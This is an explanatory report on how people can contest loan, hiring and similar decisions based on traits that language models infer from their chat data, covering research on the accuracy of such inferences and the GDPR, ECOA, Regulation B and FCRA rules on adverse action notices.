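# Contesting decisions based on what AI infers from chat data

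## From a conversation to an adverse decision

People ask chatbots to tidy a CV, plan the repayment of a debt or explain a symptom, and the companies behind the chatbots usually keep the messages. Chat data means the messages a person exchanges with a conversational AI system and any records kept of them. A language model, the kind of AI that runs such systems, can use those records to infer a trait the person never stated, such as anxiety or an unstable income. These inferred traits matter most when they contribute to a consequential decision, which is one that affects a person's access to credit, work, housing, insurance, health care, education or public services, or the terms they get. Someone who loses out in this way may want to contest the decision, which means challenging it as wrong or unjustified and having someone who can change it reconsider it.

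Wachter and Mittelstadt described this difficulty in 2018, before chatbots became common. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, they argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, which people have much weaker rights to learn of, correct or delete than other personal data. They attributed this partly to the EU's Court of Justice, which had held that data protection law is not meant to ensure accurate decisions. The practical problem remains, although their account of the case law has become dated since the court ruled on automated credit scoring in 2023 and 2025.

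### A loan refused after a chat

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan, and the lender's chat assistant asks about her work. She types that she is between contracts, is sleeping badly and may have mixed up a date. The lender's system stores the exchange, and a language model uses it to fill two fields in her file with "unstable income" and "possible depression". A scoring model takes the file as input, and the lender refuses the loan.

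Information is lost along the way. A contractor with a signed agreement starting next month could truthfully type "between contracts", which describes one moment, but "unstable income" is a judgement about a pattern over time. Bad sleep can accompany depression, but also a new baby. Once the label is in the file, the next reader sees a plain statement, without the sentence behind it or any uncertainty in the model's output. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) warn in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* that machine learning produces probable and uncertain knowledge, and that people applying for a loan or insurance may suffer when others treat it as fact.

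*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out a simple form for the final step. The lender cannot observe whether the applicant will repay, so it estimates the probability of repayment, p(x), from the recorded information x. It lends if p(x) > τ, where the threshold τ reflects how much risk it accepts. In an invented example, τ is 0.80 and her score is 0.74. Deleting "possible depression" would raise the score to 0.76, while replacing "unstable income" with "regular contract work" would raise it to 0.83. She may be right to object to both labels, but only the correction about income would change the decision.

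### Where chat data already feeds decisions and profiles

Lenders have built most of the pieces of this chain. Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in the financial services industry* (2025) cites a survey of 420 financial businesses by Temenos, a banking software company, in which 75% of banks were exploring generative AI and about half of those had deployed it or were doing so. The article summarises a talk whose speakers described chatbots that answer borrowers' questions at the start of a mortgage application, and AI that extracts data on default risk during underwriting, when a lender assesses the loan. The speakers presented these as separate possible uses, which the hypothetical case combines.

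Some products come closer. Rocket Mortgage, an online lender, announced a system called Rocket Logic in 2024. In a discussion of AI in underwriting, WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026) describes the system as drawing on proprietary data and call transcripts. Like a chat log, a call transcript gives the lender a record of the borrower's own words. Addy AI, a mortgage software company, offers an app inside ChatGPT. National Mortgage Professional's *Addy AI Launches ChatGPT App For Mortgage Pre-Underwriting* quotes the company as saying that a borrower's first AI conversation can become "the beginning of a real, structured loan workflow", though the company adds that the app does not replace formal underwriting decisions. The patent site Prosecution Insights lists an application for a "chat manager" that extracts borrower details from a conversation and connects to an automated underwriting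 system, but the filing does not show that anyone uses it.

The mortgage company Better has put its credit decision engine, Tinman, inside ChatGPT, but National Mortgage Professional's *Better.com Launches Conversational Mortgage Credit Engine In ChatGPT* describes the tool's users as lenders' staff rather than borrowers.

Credit research also uses character judgements written in free text. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) compares human-written and AI-refined descriptions of borrowers as predictors of default. One description, of a borrower who repaid, opens by calling him honest and notes how cooperative he was during the loan investigation. These descriptions are an assessor's words about the borrower, and chat data would add the borrower's own words.

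In hiring, the conversation can itself be the test. Sapia.ai, an Australian company, sells employers job interviews conducted by text chat. Its models score the typed answers of candidates, who at least know that they are being interviewed.

People write to general chatbots with no application in mind. As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a lender, employer or insurer deciding on an application from someone's general chatbot logs. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Your ChatGPT history as a hiring test?* (2026) analyses the closest example, an unverified Reddit post claiming that an interviewer told a candidate to open ChatGPT and have it analyse the candidate's "behavioral tendencies" from past conversations. If this happened, it may well have broken US disability law, according to the blog, because employers may not make disability-related inquiries before a conditional job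 offer. Many people's chat histories touch on burnout, medication or depression, so a summary would predictably mention them, whatever the interviewer intended.

General chatbots are known to build profiles for advertising and advice. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and ads they see, in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking may get ads for hiking boots. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement for users on its free and cheapest paid plans, whose past chats and memory can help select ads if they have left personalisation on. The company also estimates from usage which users are under 18, and shows them no ads. OpenAI says that advertisers never receive the chats. Meta does not use conversations about health to show ads, and OpenAI places no ads near them, but both exclusions require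 a system to recognise which conversations are about health.

A general chatbot comes closest to a lender when it handles users' finances. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, US users can connect their bank accounts and their credit report from the credit bureau Experian, and ChatGPT can save "financial memories" of what they tell it, such as a debt to their parents. So far the data flows from the bank and the bureau to the chatbot. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how data might also flow the other way. A user could get a credit card recommendation, see her odds of approval and submit the application, all inside ChatGPT. The document does not specify which messages or memories, if any, would be sent with the application.

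Chat data can also reach third parties without the user or the chatbot company intending it. Koi, a security firm, examined a group of browser extensions with more than eight million users and found code that captured every prompt and reply on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other services. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker and, according to its privacy policy, discloses the prompts for marketing analytics. Koi identified no lender, employer or insurer among the recipients, but people whose conversations were captured have no obvious way to find out who received them.

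### Four things the applicant can dispute

The recorded words are the easiest part to contest, because there is something to check them against. A speech-to-text program may have dropped a "not", or her partner may have typed the message on a shared account. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar case. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the record is wrong or out of date. They conclude that the most reliable way for the bank to catch the error is to show her the record and ask whether it is right. Freiesleben and colleagues add that such an error should undo the decision if she can prove the true value and the lender's own model gives a different result with it.

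If the transcript is accurate and she disputes the inferred trait instead, her task is harder. Häuselmann and Custers point out that a person who invokes the GDPR's right to correction has to supply objectively verifiable evidence of what is accurate. That is possible for a date of birth, but a prediction concerns events that have not happened yet, and no outside measure can settle what someone's emotional state is. People also often do not know that the inference exists, because companies treat it as a trade secret. The applicant could dispute "unstable income" with three years of invoices, at least as a claim about the past. "Possible depression" is nearly irrefutable, because a doctor's letter saying that she has no diagnosis does not show that depression was never a possibility.

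She can also accept the trait and dispute its relevance, for example if she is depressed but has never missed a payment. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. They argue that his complaint had to show that a better score would have got him an interview, that the score reflected his illness, and that the illness was not relevant enough to the work. He had earlier job reports to support the last two points. Another candidate with the same score and no such reports might have had no case. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose shifting part of this burden to the organisation, which for high-risk inferences would have to show in advance why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is reliable.

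The decision can be wrong even if every entry in the file is true and relevant, because the file is incomplete. The applicant may have savings at another bank, or a signed contract that the assistant never asked about. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, and they distinguish between a decision that follows correctly from the recorded information and one that is right about the person. The lender's model has no input for a fact nobody planned to collect. The applicant therefore has to explain why the contract raises her chance of repaying by enough to change the decision, and in practice she ends up negotiating with a person.

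### Explanation, correction, contesting and recourse

What she needs depends on which of these disputes she has, and the usual words for the remedies blur together easily.

An explanation of the lender's refusal helps her only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually determined the output. "Insufficient income history" sounds plausible, but it would mislead her if the depression label had caused the refusal. A popular form is the counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the input that would have changed the decision. Many counterfactuals are true at once. "Had you asked for a smaller loan, we would have approved it" may be accurate but gives her no information about either label. Huang and Grote stress that her interests and the lender's diverge here, so a lender that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose a harmless one. Chatbot explanations can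 also be incomplete. OpenAI lets users see some of the sources behind a personalised reply, but cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped it.

Correcting the record leaves the decision in place. With the invented figures above, she could get "possible depression" deleted and still fall short at 0.76. A correction also applies only to the system where she makes it. For example, a ChatGPT user can delete a financial memory, but she has to dispute an error in her credit report with Experian, because ChatGPT cannot do it for her.

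Contesting a refusal means challenging that particular decision on the grounds that it may be wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and say the information given to a refused person should be enough to trigger a review. That seems right for chat data, since an applicant who has never seen the labels inferred from her chats can seldom prove that they decided the outcome.

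Recourse is advice on what she could change about herself to get a better decision next time, and it is given on the assumption that the refusal was correct. "Apply again once you have a twelve-month contract" is recourse, and may be useful. Recourse becomes perverse when applied to "possible depression", because the easiest thing for her to change is what she tells the assistant, and she would learn to say less.

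How much of this she can demand depends mainly on three bodies of law. In the United States, credit law requires a lender that refuses her to send an adverse action notice saying why or whose information it relied on. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her rights over the accuracy of consumer reports, which contain information that consumer reporting agencies regularly assemble on people and supply to others for eligibility decisions. In the European Union, the GDPR gives her rights to access and correct her data. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, made without meaningful human involvement, that have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives her a right to contest them.

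## What audits of chat histories show about inferred traits

People who want to dispute an inferred trait need some idea of how AI infers such traits and how often it is wrong. Companies publish little about either, so much of the evidence comes from chat histories that people export and give to researchers.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

ChatGPT keeps short notes about a user, called memories, and draws on them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users who had requested their data under the GDPR's right of access and donated it. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and nearly three quarters were men. To find the memories, the researchers searched each history for messages in which ChatGPT's internal "bio" tool confirmed an update, then traced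 each confirmation back to the saved note and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories, all from 65 of the 80 users.

ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without being asked. The researchers counted an entry as requested if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "save", and only 84 entries met that test. This method would have missed requests worded differently, so 96% is probably a little high, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by missed requests.

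The researchers had GPT-4o label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% of entries as holding personal data and 7% as holding special category data, on which Article 22 places extra limits. Health was the most common kind. By these labels, 54% of participants had at least one special category entry, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. Two of the researchers also labelled a random 100 entries by hand, agreeing with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time. This check is weak support for the 7% figure in particular, because a random 100 entries would contain only about seven special category ones. The 28% figure is arguably too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. A note saved to someone's account usually qualifies.

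The labels for psychological content are more reliable. GPT-4o found psychological content in 52% of entries, using categories from research on how people understand each other's minds, and it matched the human annotators 93% of the time. The category is broad, and 73% of these entries recorded a desire, such as a preference or a goal, while only 14% recorded an emotion. Some would still interest a lender, such as one noting that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of financial constraints and limited access to doctors.

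Although 84% of the content was grounded in what users had written, this figure measures shared wording, not truth. If a user types "my sister has been depressed since she lost her job" and the system saves "user has been depressed since losing job", most of the words match, but the note is false. The comparison text also included the user's earlier memories, so an early mistake could count as support for a later one. When only the triggering message was used for comparison, the overlap fell to 47%.

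Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history, which is closer to what people would dispute. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. That 9% is about 185 of the 2,050 memories, an average of nearly three for each person who had any memories. On a sample of 50 memories, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time. Some of the low ratings arose because it could not see files that users had uploaded. In other cases, the memory went beyond what the user had said. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

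Users can read and delete saved memories, but a model can also infer traits from their messages on demand, and those traits don't appear in their settings.

### Age, gender and country from anonymised logs

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella ran a similar test on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. The language model Llama 3.3 first removed every message in which users declared a demographic trait, such as "as a single mother", and then guessed the three attributes from the remaining messages.

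They scored the guesses with F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's labels for a group that are right and recall R is the share of that group that the model finds. The averages, weighted by group size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For gender and country, the model typically needed only the first 5% of a history to settle on the right answer. The paper doesn't make clear whether place names stayed in the remaining messages, which would have made country much easier to guess.

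The averages hide differences in accuracy between groups. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It correctly identified 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistani ones. In 124 cases it named a country outside the four in the study, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or the United Kingdom. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's reasons for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes: technical topics suggested a man, technical skill suggested a Westerner, fluent English suggested an American, and contemporary interests suggested someone young. The stated reasons may not reflect how the model made its guesses, but the errors are consistent with these stereotypes.

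Wrong labels of this sort are systematic, which matters in a dispute. A Nigerian engineer who writes fluent English would probably get the same wrong label from any lender using that model, and deleting one message would not help, since no single message caused the error.

For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers repeated the test on Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing. Chat histories gave the best results for education (0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52), while searches did better on gender, religion and income. The gender scores, all between 0.86 and 0.90, look better than they are because 174 of the 212 users were men. Monthly income, the attribute most closely related to a credit decision, was hard to guess from any source. With income split into four bands, the best score was 0.62, from Google searches, against 0.56 from chats. The participants were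 younger, more technically skilled and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, and Zaman and Garimella tested only one model. Results could differ for another group or a newer model.

### What one mental health conversation reveals

Health is harder to study this way because few people will donate conversations about their health along with their medical details. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) used simulated conversations instead in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They drew 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had Anthropic's Claude play each person, with instructions to talk casually and treat personal details as private. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. Separately, GPT-5.4 read each transcript and made up to three ranked guesses for each of 21 attributes.

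In the worst case, it recovered 15 of the 21 profile details from a single conversation if any of its three guesses counted, and 11 on first guesses alone. The reconstructed person was a married 43-year-old health practitioner with a master's degree and a child at home, who had anxiety and depression and had stopped counselling within the past year. The average conversation revealed 33% of the profile on first guesses and 41% on any of three. Distress level made no difference to how much a conversation revealed, and conversation length made only a small difference.

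Accuracy varied widely by attribute. When GPT-5.4 made a first guess, it was right 95% of the time about mental health conditions and 73% about the level of depression, but only 40% about how often the person had emotional support. It guessed income relative to the poverty line in just eight conversations and got three right. One of its best results, 99.6% accuracy within three guesses on a distress scale, is uninformative because the scale has only three levels.

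The simulated patients also said more about their illness than real ones do. Wang and colleagues compared the simulated transcripts with real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation in both sets, but it could assess the level of depression in 86% of the simulated conversations and only 27% of the real ones. It could assess sex in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The real sessions had no patient profiles against which to check the model's guesses. The study is therefore good evidence that a short conversation can expose a great deal, but it is poor evidence of how often a label such as "possible depression" is right about a real person.

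### Personality from ordinary chat

Researchers have more directly tested whether AI can infer personality, which is likely to interest employers. Most use the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4, then filled in a personality questionnaire. Some participants got a bot told to assess their personality without their noticing, some got one that tried to get to know them, and others got an ordinary helpful assistant.

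The average correlation, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly, was 0.44 for the assessing bot, 0.22 for the friendly one and 0.12 for the assistant. Squaring these figures shows that the scores accounted for about 20%, 5% and 1% of the differences between people. The design of the chatbot therefore mattered far more than what people chose to talk about. Participants found the assessing bot just as natural and pleasant as the friendly one. A lender's assistant that makes small talk could be used to infer much more about an applicant than one that only answers questions, and the applicant would probably not notice the difference.

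*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) analyzed 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three classes on each trait. It beat chance in several cases but not all. The largest gain the paper highlights is for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline. If the baseline were one in three, that would mean an accuracy of about 48%. A Euronews report on the study, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), gives the best accuracy as 61% and adds that longer histories helped. The model struggled with conscientiousness, which is probably the trait an employer or a lender would most like to know.

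Newer and larger models may well do better. But a classifier that is right 61% of the time at best is wrong about roughly two people in five. That error rate is tolerable for choosing advertisements, but it is hard to defend when the inference is recorded in a person's file.

### What a flag is worth when the trait is rare

Even a much better model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical case, 5% of loan applicants have some trait, and a model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 have the trait, and the model flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who do not have it, so only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are right. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, because the model is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

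In general, if p is the share of people with the trait, s the share of them that the model catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on p, the proportion of people who have the trait. If p were 30%, as might happen among patients at a clinic, the same model's flags would be right 79% of the time. This is one reason the accuracy figures from Wang and colleagues would not carry over to loan applicants. By design, a third of the study's profiles had serious psychological distress, far more than in the general population. Catching everyone with the trait would raise the share of correct flags only from 32% to 34%, whereas wrongly flagging 1% of people without the trait, instead of 10%, would raise it to 83%.

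This argument is useful to the applicant whose file lists "possible depression". If the invented figures held for her lender, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the label was wrong, before she gave any evidence about herself. She would not need a doctor's letter to object to a record that presents the flag as a fact.

The lender can fairly reply that a flagged applicant is more than six times as likely to have the trait as an average one (32% against 5%), and that lending works on odds. She can use these figures to rebut the claim that she is depressed, but not the claim that people with her flag have the trait more often. Against that second claim, she has to argue that the trait does not bear on repayment, or bring evidence about her own case. She would also need to know p, s and f, which only the lender or its vendor can measure, and often neither has done so.

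A model can also miss people who have a rare trait. In Zaman and Garimella's study, 59 of the 1,057 users were 45 or older (5.6%, close to the rate in the invented example), and the model correctly identified none of them. Because the group was small, this barely lowered the average score for age. The model would have placed an older applicant in a younger bracket every time, and she would have had little reason to suspect this from the published average.

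### Traits with nothing to check against

Measuring s and f requires knowing who really has the trait. Documents can settle that for age, country, employer or last year's income. Tests can settle it for skills, so someone whom a system had labelled a computer novice could take one. *ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025) inferred IT knowledge from troubleshooting chats and compared the results with questionnaire scores, although the chatting users were simulations modelled on 63 real respondents.

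A diagnosis is an intermediate case. A medical record can confirm that a doctor diagnosed depression, but the lack of a record cannot rule out depression, as with the applicant's "possible depression".

Inferred personality traits are checked against people's own answers about themselves. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from 20 short guided chats with scores from a standard questionnaire and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 among 33 participants. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe true personality directly, which makes this kind of validation circular. When the chat and questionnaire scores disagree, no third source can show which is wrong. Participants' own opinions don't settle it either, since they rated both sets of scores about 4 out of 5 for accuracy even though the two often differed.

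Moods and other passing states are the hardest to check, since they may be gone by the time anyone asks. A weaker test is whether the system gives the same answer twice. For *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (2026), Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska of the telecoms company Orange ran three models repeatedly on the same call-centre conversations. Only 31 of the 213 measures they tried of the caller's state met their criteria for reliability. Many of the others became stable when averaged over many calls, which makes them useful to a company studying its customer service, but not as statements about one caller.

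These were recordings of phone calls and the models are no longer the newest, so the proportion may not hold for typed chats today, but the method would transfer easily. An applicant who cannot prove that she was not anxious could ask the lender to run the same transcript through the same system five times. If only two runs return "anxious", the label reflects chance at least as much as it reflects her. Consistent results prove less than inconsistent ones, because a model that relies on a stereotype may repeat it every time.

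### Which inferences people accept

The studies described so far leave out the views of the people concerned. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and linked each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users in the United States rated about twelve inferences each. They chose half themselves, and the tool picked the other half because they were sensitive.

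Participants were generally more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They reacted worst to inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One participant did not deny the suggestion that she might be socially isolated, but she had not expected the system to infer it.

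Some of the errors participants spotted would be serious in a loan or job file. When a participant pasted in a job advertisement, the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. It took a one-off request as a sign of a lasting habit, and brainstorming for a class on acting as a sign of an interest in acting. In other cases, someone else using the same account had written the messages. In each case the chat log was accurate, and the mistake was assuming that people type only about themselves. Seeing the source messages let participants distinguish these misreadings from inventions, and a refused applicant would need to see the messages for the same reason.

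Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 for the AI platform improving its own conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about lenders, employers or insurers, but people would probably be no more comfortable with them using inferred traits.

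The sample is small and unusually familiar with AI, and the tool's inferences are not necessarily the ones OpenAI's systems would draw. The study is more useful as evidence of what participants wanted done with inferences about them. They wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, but some were content for accurate, private ones to exist as long as nobody else could use them. Fifteen of the 215 inferences were accurate but unwelcome, on subjects such as gender identity and unpublished research. A right to correct errors does not help people in these cases, who could only object to the use of the inference.

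## A refused loan and the US adverse action notice

The applicant can object to a label in her file only if she learns that the lender used it. In the United States, her best chance of learning this comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s law that bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B and its official commentary. According to the CFPB, the Act covers every method of evaluating credit, so it still applies when a lender has a language model read the chat.

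### Who must explain a refusal, and when

The creditor, here the lender, has the duty to explain. The CFPB defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including by setting the terms. A company that only takes applications and passes them on, as a general chatbot might, has to obey the ban on discrimination but doesn't have to send the applicant a notice. The commentary also counts some outsiders who influence a decision as creditors, such as a company that will buy the loan only if it approves of it. The vendor that supplied the label "unstable income" probably isn't a creditor if it supplied only that input and never saw the outcome.

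She must also have applied for credit, and a chat can make it unclear whether she has. An application is a request for credit made under the lender's procedures, both those it states and those it follows in practice. Whether an inquiry counts as an application depends on how the lender responds. A question to the assistant about interest rates is only an inquiry, but if the assistant evaluates what she typed, decides that she would not qualify and tells her so, the lender has treated the inquiry as an application and owes her a notice. An assistant that answers "you would not be approved on that income" could trigger this duty without anyone at the lender noticing.

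The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets the deadlines. Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify her. A notice of refusal must be in writing and must include either the reasons or a statement that she can ask for them. If the notice only says she can ask, she has 60 days to do so and the lender has 30 more to answer, so she might not learn why she was refused until 120 days after completing her application. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give all of this information orally.

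If an applicant accepts a smaller or more expensive loan than she asked for, Regulation B does not count the change as adverse action, so a label could raise her interest rate without an adverse action notice. If she applies to several lenders through one intermediary and accepts an offer from one of them, the others don't have to explain their refusals.

The rule also doesn't help her much with the signed contract, because an application is complete once it contains the information this lender regularly obtains and considers.

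### What counts as a reason

The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Telling her that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal factor, even if its connection with repayment is unclear to her. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB doubts that more than four would help an applicant.

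However, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This omission matters little for a conventional factor, because she knows how long she has lived at her address. It matters more when the factor is something a language model inferred about her from a chat, because she does not know what the inference was.

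The commentary allows various methods of choosing the principal reasons and describes two. Both compare her points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. An invented scorecard shows that the choice of average can matter. Each point is one percentage point of her estimated probability of repaying, so she has 74 points and needs 80.

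| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income label | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Existing debts | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Health label | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 81 | 86 |

Suppose the lender lists two reasons. Compared with applicants who just passed, she falls short by 8 points on the income label and 2 on the health label, so the notice would list both. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 9 points on the income label, 4 on existing debts and 2 on the health label, so the notice would list income and debts but leave out the health label, "possible depression". The model and the refusal are the same in both cases. Whether the omission is lawful depends on whether a factor worth 2 points is a principal reason, and Regulation B sets no cut-off.

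Many modern models do not add up points, so lenders need another way to divide a score among inputs that interact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that a US bank has proposed for adverse action notices. The procedure ranks possible lists of reasons, all of the same length, by their average contribution to the score, which it calculates by swapping the applicant's values with those of comparison applicants. They also show that three established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a lender could satisfy one reasonable test and fail another. Researchers have separately run experiments on whether a language model's inference can be explained faithfully at all.

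### Is a language model a scoring system or a judge?

Regulation B treats scored and judgmental decisions differently. A credit scoring system evaluates applicants mechanically, from key attributes of the person and the transaction. It qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if its developers based it on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, designed it to evaluate creditworthiness, used accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. Any other way of evaluating an applicant is judgmental, including a loan officer reading a file and, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a scoring system that doesn't meet these criteria.

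A language model that reads the chat and recommends a refusal would usually count as a judgmental system under these definitions. It works mechanically, but its recommendations are not derived from the repayment records of past borrowers. A lender could change that classification by training and testing the model on such records.

In the hypothetical case, the language model only fills in two fields, and a separate model scores them. If the lender built the scoring model properly, it can qualify, with the labels as two of the factors it scores. The criteria concern whether the score predicts repayment, not whether each label is true of the applicant, so a system could pass even if its health label is wrong about most of the people it flags.

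The classification affects which reasons she gets:

- If the scoring model refuses her automatically, the reasons must come from the factors it scored, which include the two labels.
- If a loan officer decides, they must come from the factors in her record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. An officer who read only the model's summary reviewed the summary, not the chat.
- If the lender treats scores from 70 to 79 as a gray band and an officer then reads the transcript and refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

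The wording refers to a person, which leaves a gap when a language model makes a judgmental decision alone. The general requirement to describe the factors actually considered still applies, but the model has considered the whole conversation, and there is no list of scored factors to choose from. The lender might ask the model for its reasons and print the answer, but that answer would read well even if it was inaccurate.

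ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because they receive public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights. A sound scoring system may use age if it does not count against people aged 62 or over, but it may not use any of the other traits. A judgmental system may use age only to help assess some element of creditworthiness. Language models can often infer gender and country, and sometimes age, from ordinary messages, so a lender that lets a model judge the whole chat would struggle to show that these traits played no part in the decision. A lender that uses a scorecard can at least produce the list of inputs.

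### Two notices for the same refusal

Suppose the lender drafts two versions of its letter, and each also has the formal parts that Regulation B requires, such as the lender's address and the statement on discrimination. In the score notice, the explanation reads:

> We are unable to approve your application. It did not meet our lending standards, and your overall score was below the minimum we require.

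In the labels notice, it reads:

> We have declined your application, mainly because our system recorded your income as unstable and recorded possible depression. Both records were based on your messages to our online assistant on 3 March.

The score notice would fail because Regulation B specifically rules out both of its reasons. The labels notice might pass, and it lets her raise all four of her possible disputes with the lender.

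| What she disputes | With the score notice | With the labels notice |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded words | She does not know that the chat mattered | She knows which conversation to check |
| The inferred trait | She does not know that any label exists | She can send three years of invoices to answer "unstable" |
| The relevance of the trait | She has no factor to argue about | She can point out that she has never missed a payment |
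| Missing facts | She has to guess what would help | She can send the signed contract |

Regulation B does not entitle her to the transcript, so unless she kept a copy, she would have to ask the lender for one.

The labels notice also goes further than the regulation clearly requires. A lender could shorten it to "stability of income" and "health", and cite the commentary's "length of residence" example in its defense. She would then probably assume that the lender doubted her bank statements, and send more of them. Or the lender might start from one of the ten sample forms in the CFPB's appendix to the regulation, whose ready-made reasons include temporary or irregular employment. That reason is close to the truth, but she still wouldn't learn that it was inferred from a chat.

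She could argue that "stability of income" in the shortened version does not accurately describe the factor, because the lender scored a language model's guess about her income's stability and never measured the stability itself. The lender could reply that the guess is how the factor came to count against her, and that the lender need not describe this. The text supports both readings, but the argument for hers is stronger where an applicant could not have known that the source existed.

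The health reason could cause the lender more trouble. ECOA does not protect health, but section 604(g)(2) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) generally prohibits creditors from using medical information to decide who is eligible for credit. The Act's definition of medical information includes information about a person's mental health derived from the consumer, which arguably covers an inference from her remark about sleeping badly. If it does, a notice that gave this reason would be evidence that the lender broke the law. The lender therefore has a good reason not to use the label, but if it does use it, it also has a reason to leave it out of the notice.

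Even a full and accurate notice would not give her a right to have the refusal reconsidered. She can write to the lender, which is free to ignore her, or apply again, which starts a new 30-day period. She can sue under ECOA if the reasons are missing or false. Regulation B excuses a mechanical, electronic or clerical error in a notice if it was inadvertent and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A lender whose software printed the wrong reason might try this defense, but it would be hard to sustain if the lender had never tested how the software chooses reasons.

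### When the information comes from someone else

The FCRA adds separate duties when a lender relies on outside information. Under section 615(a), a lender that refuses her even partly because of a consumer report must name the consumer reporting agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days. She can then dispute errors with the agency.

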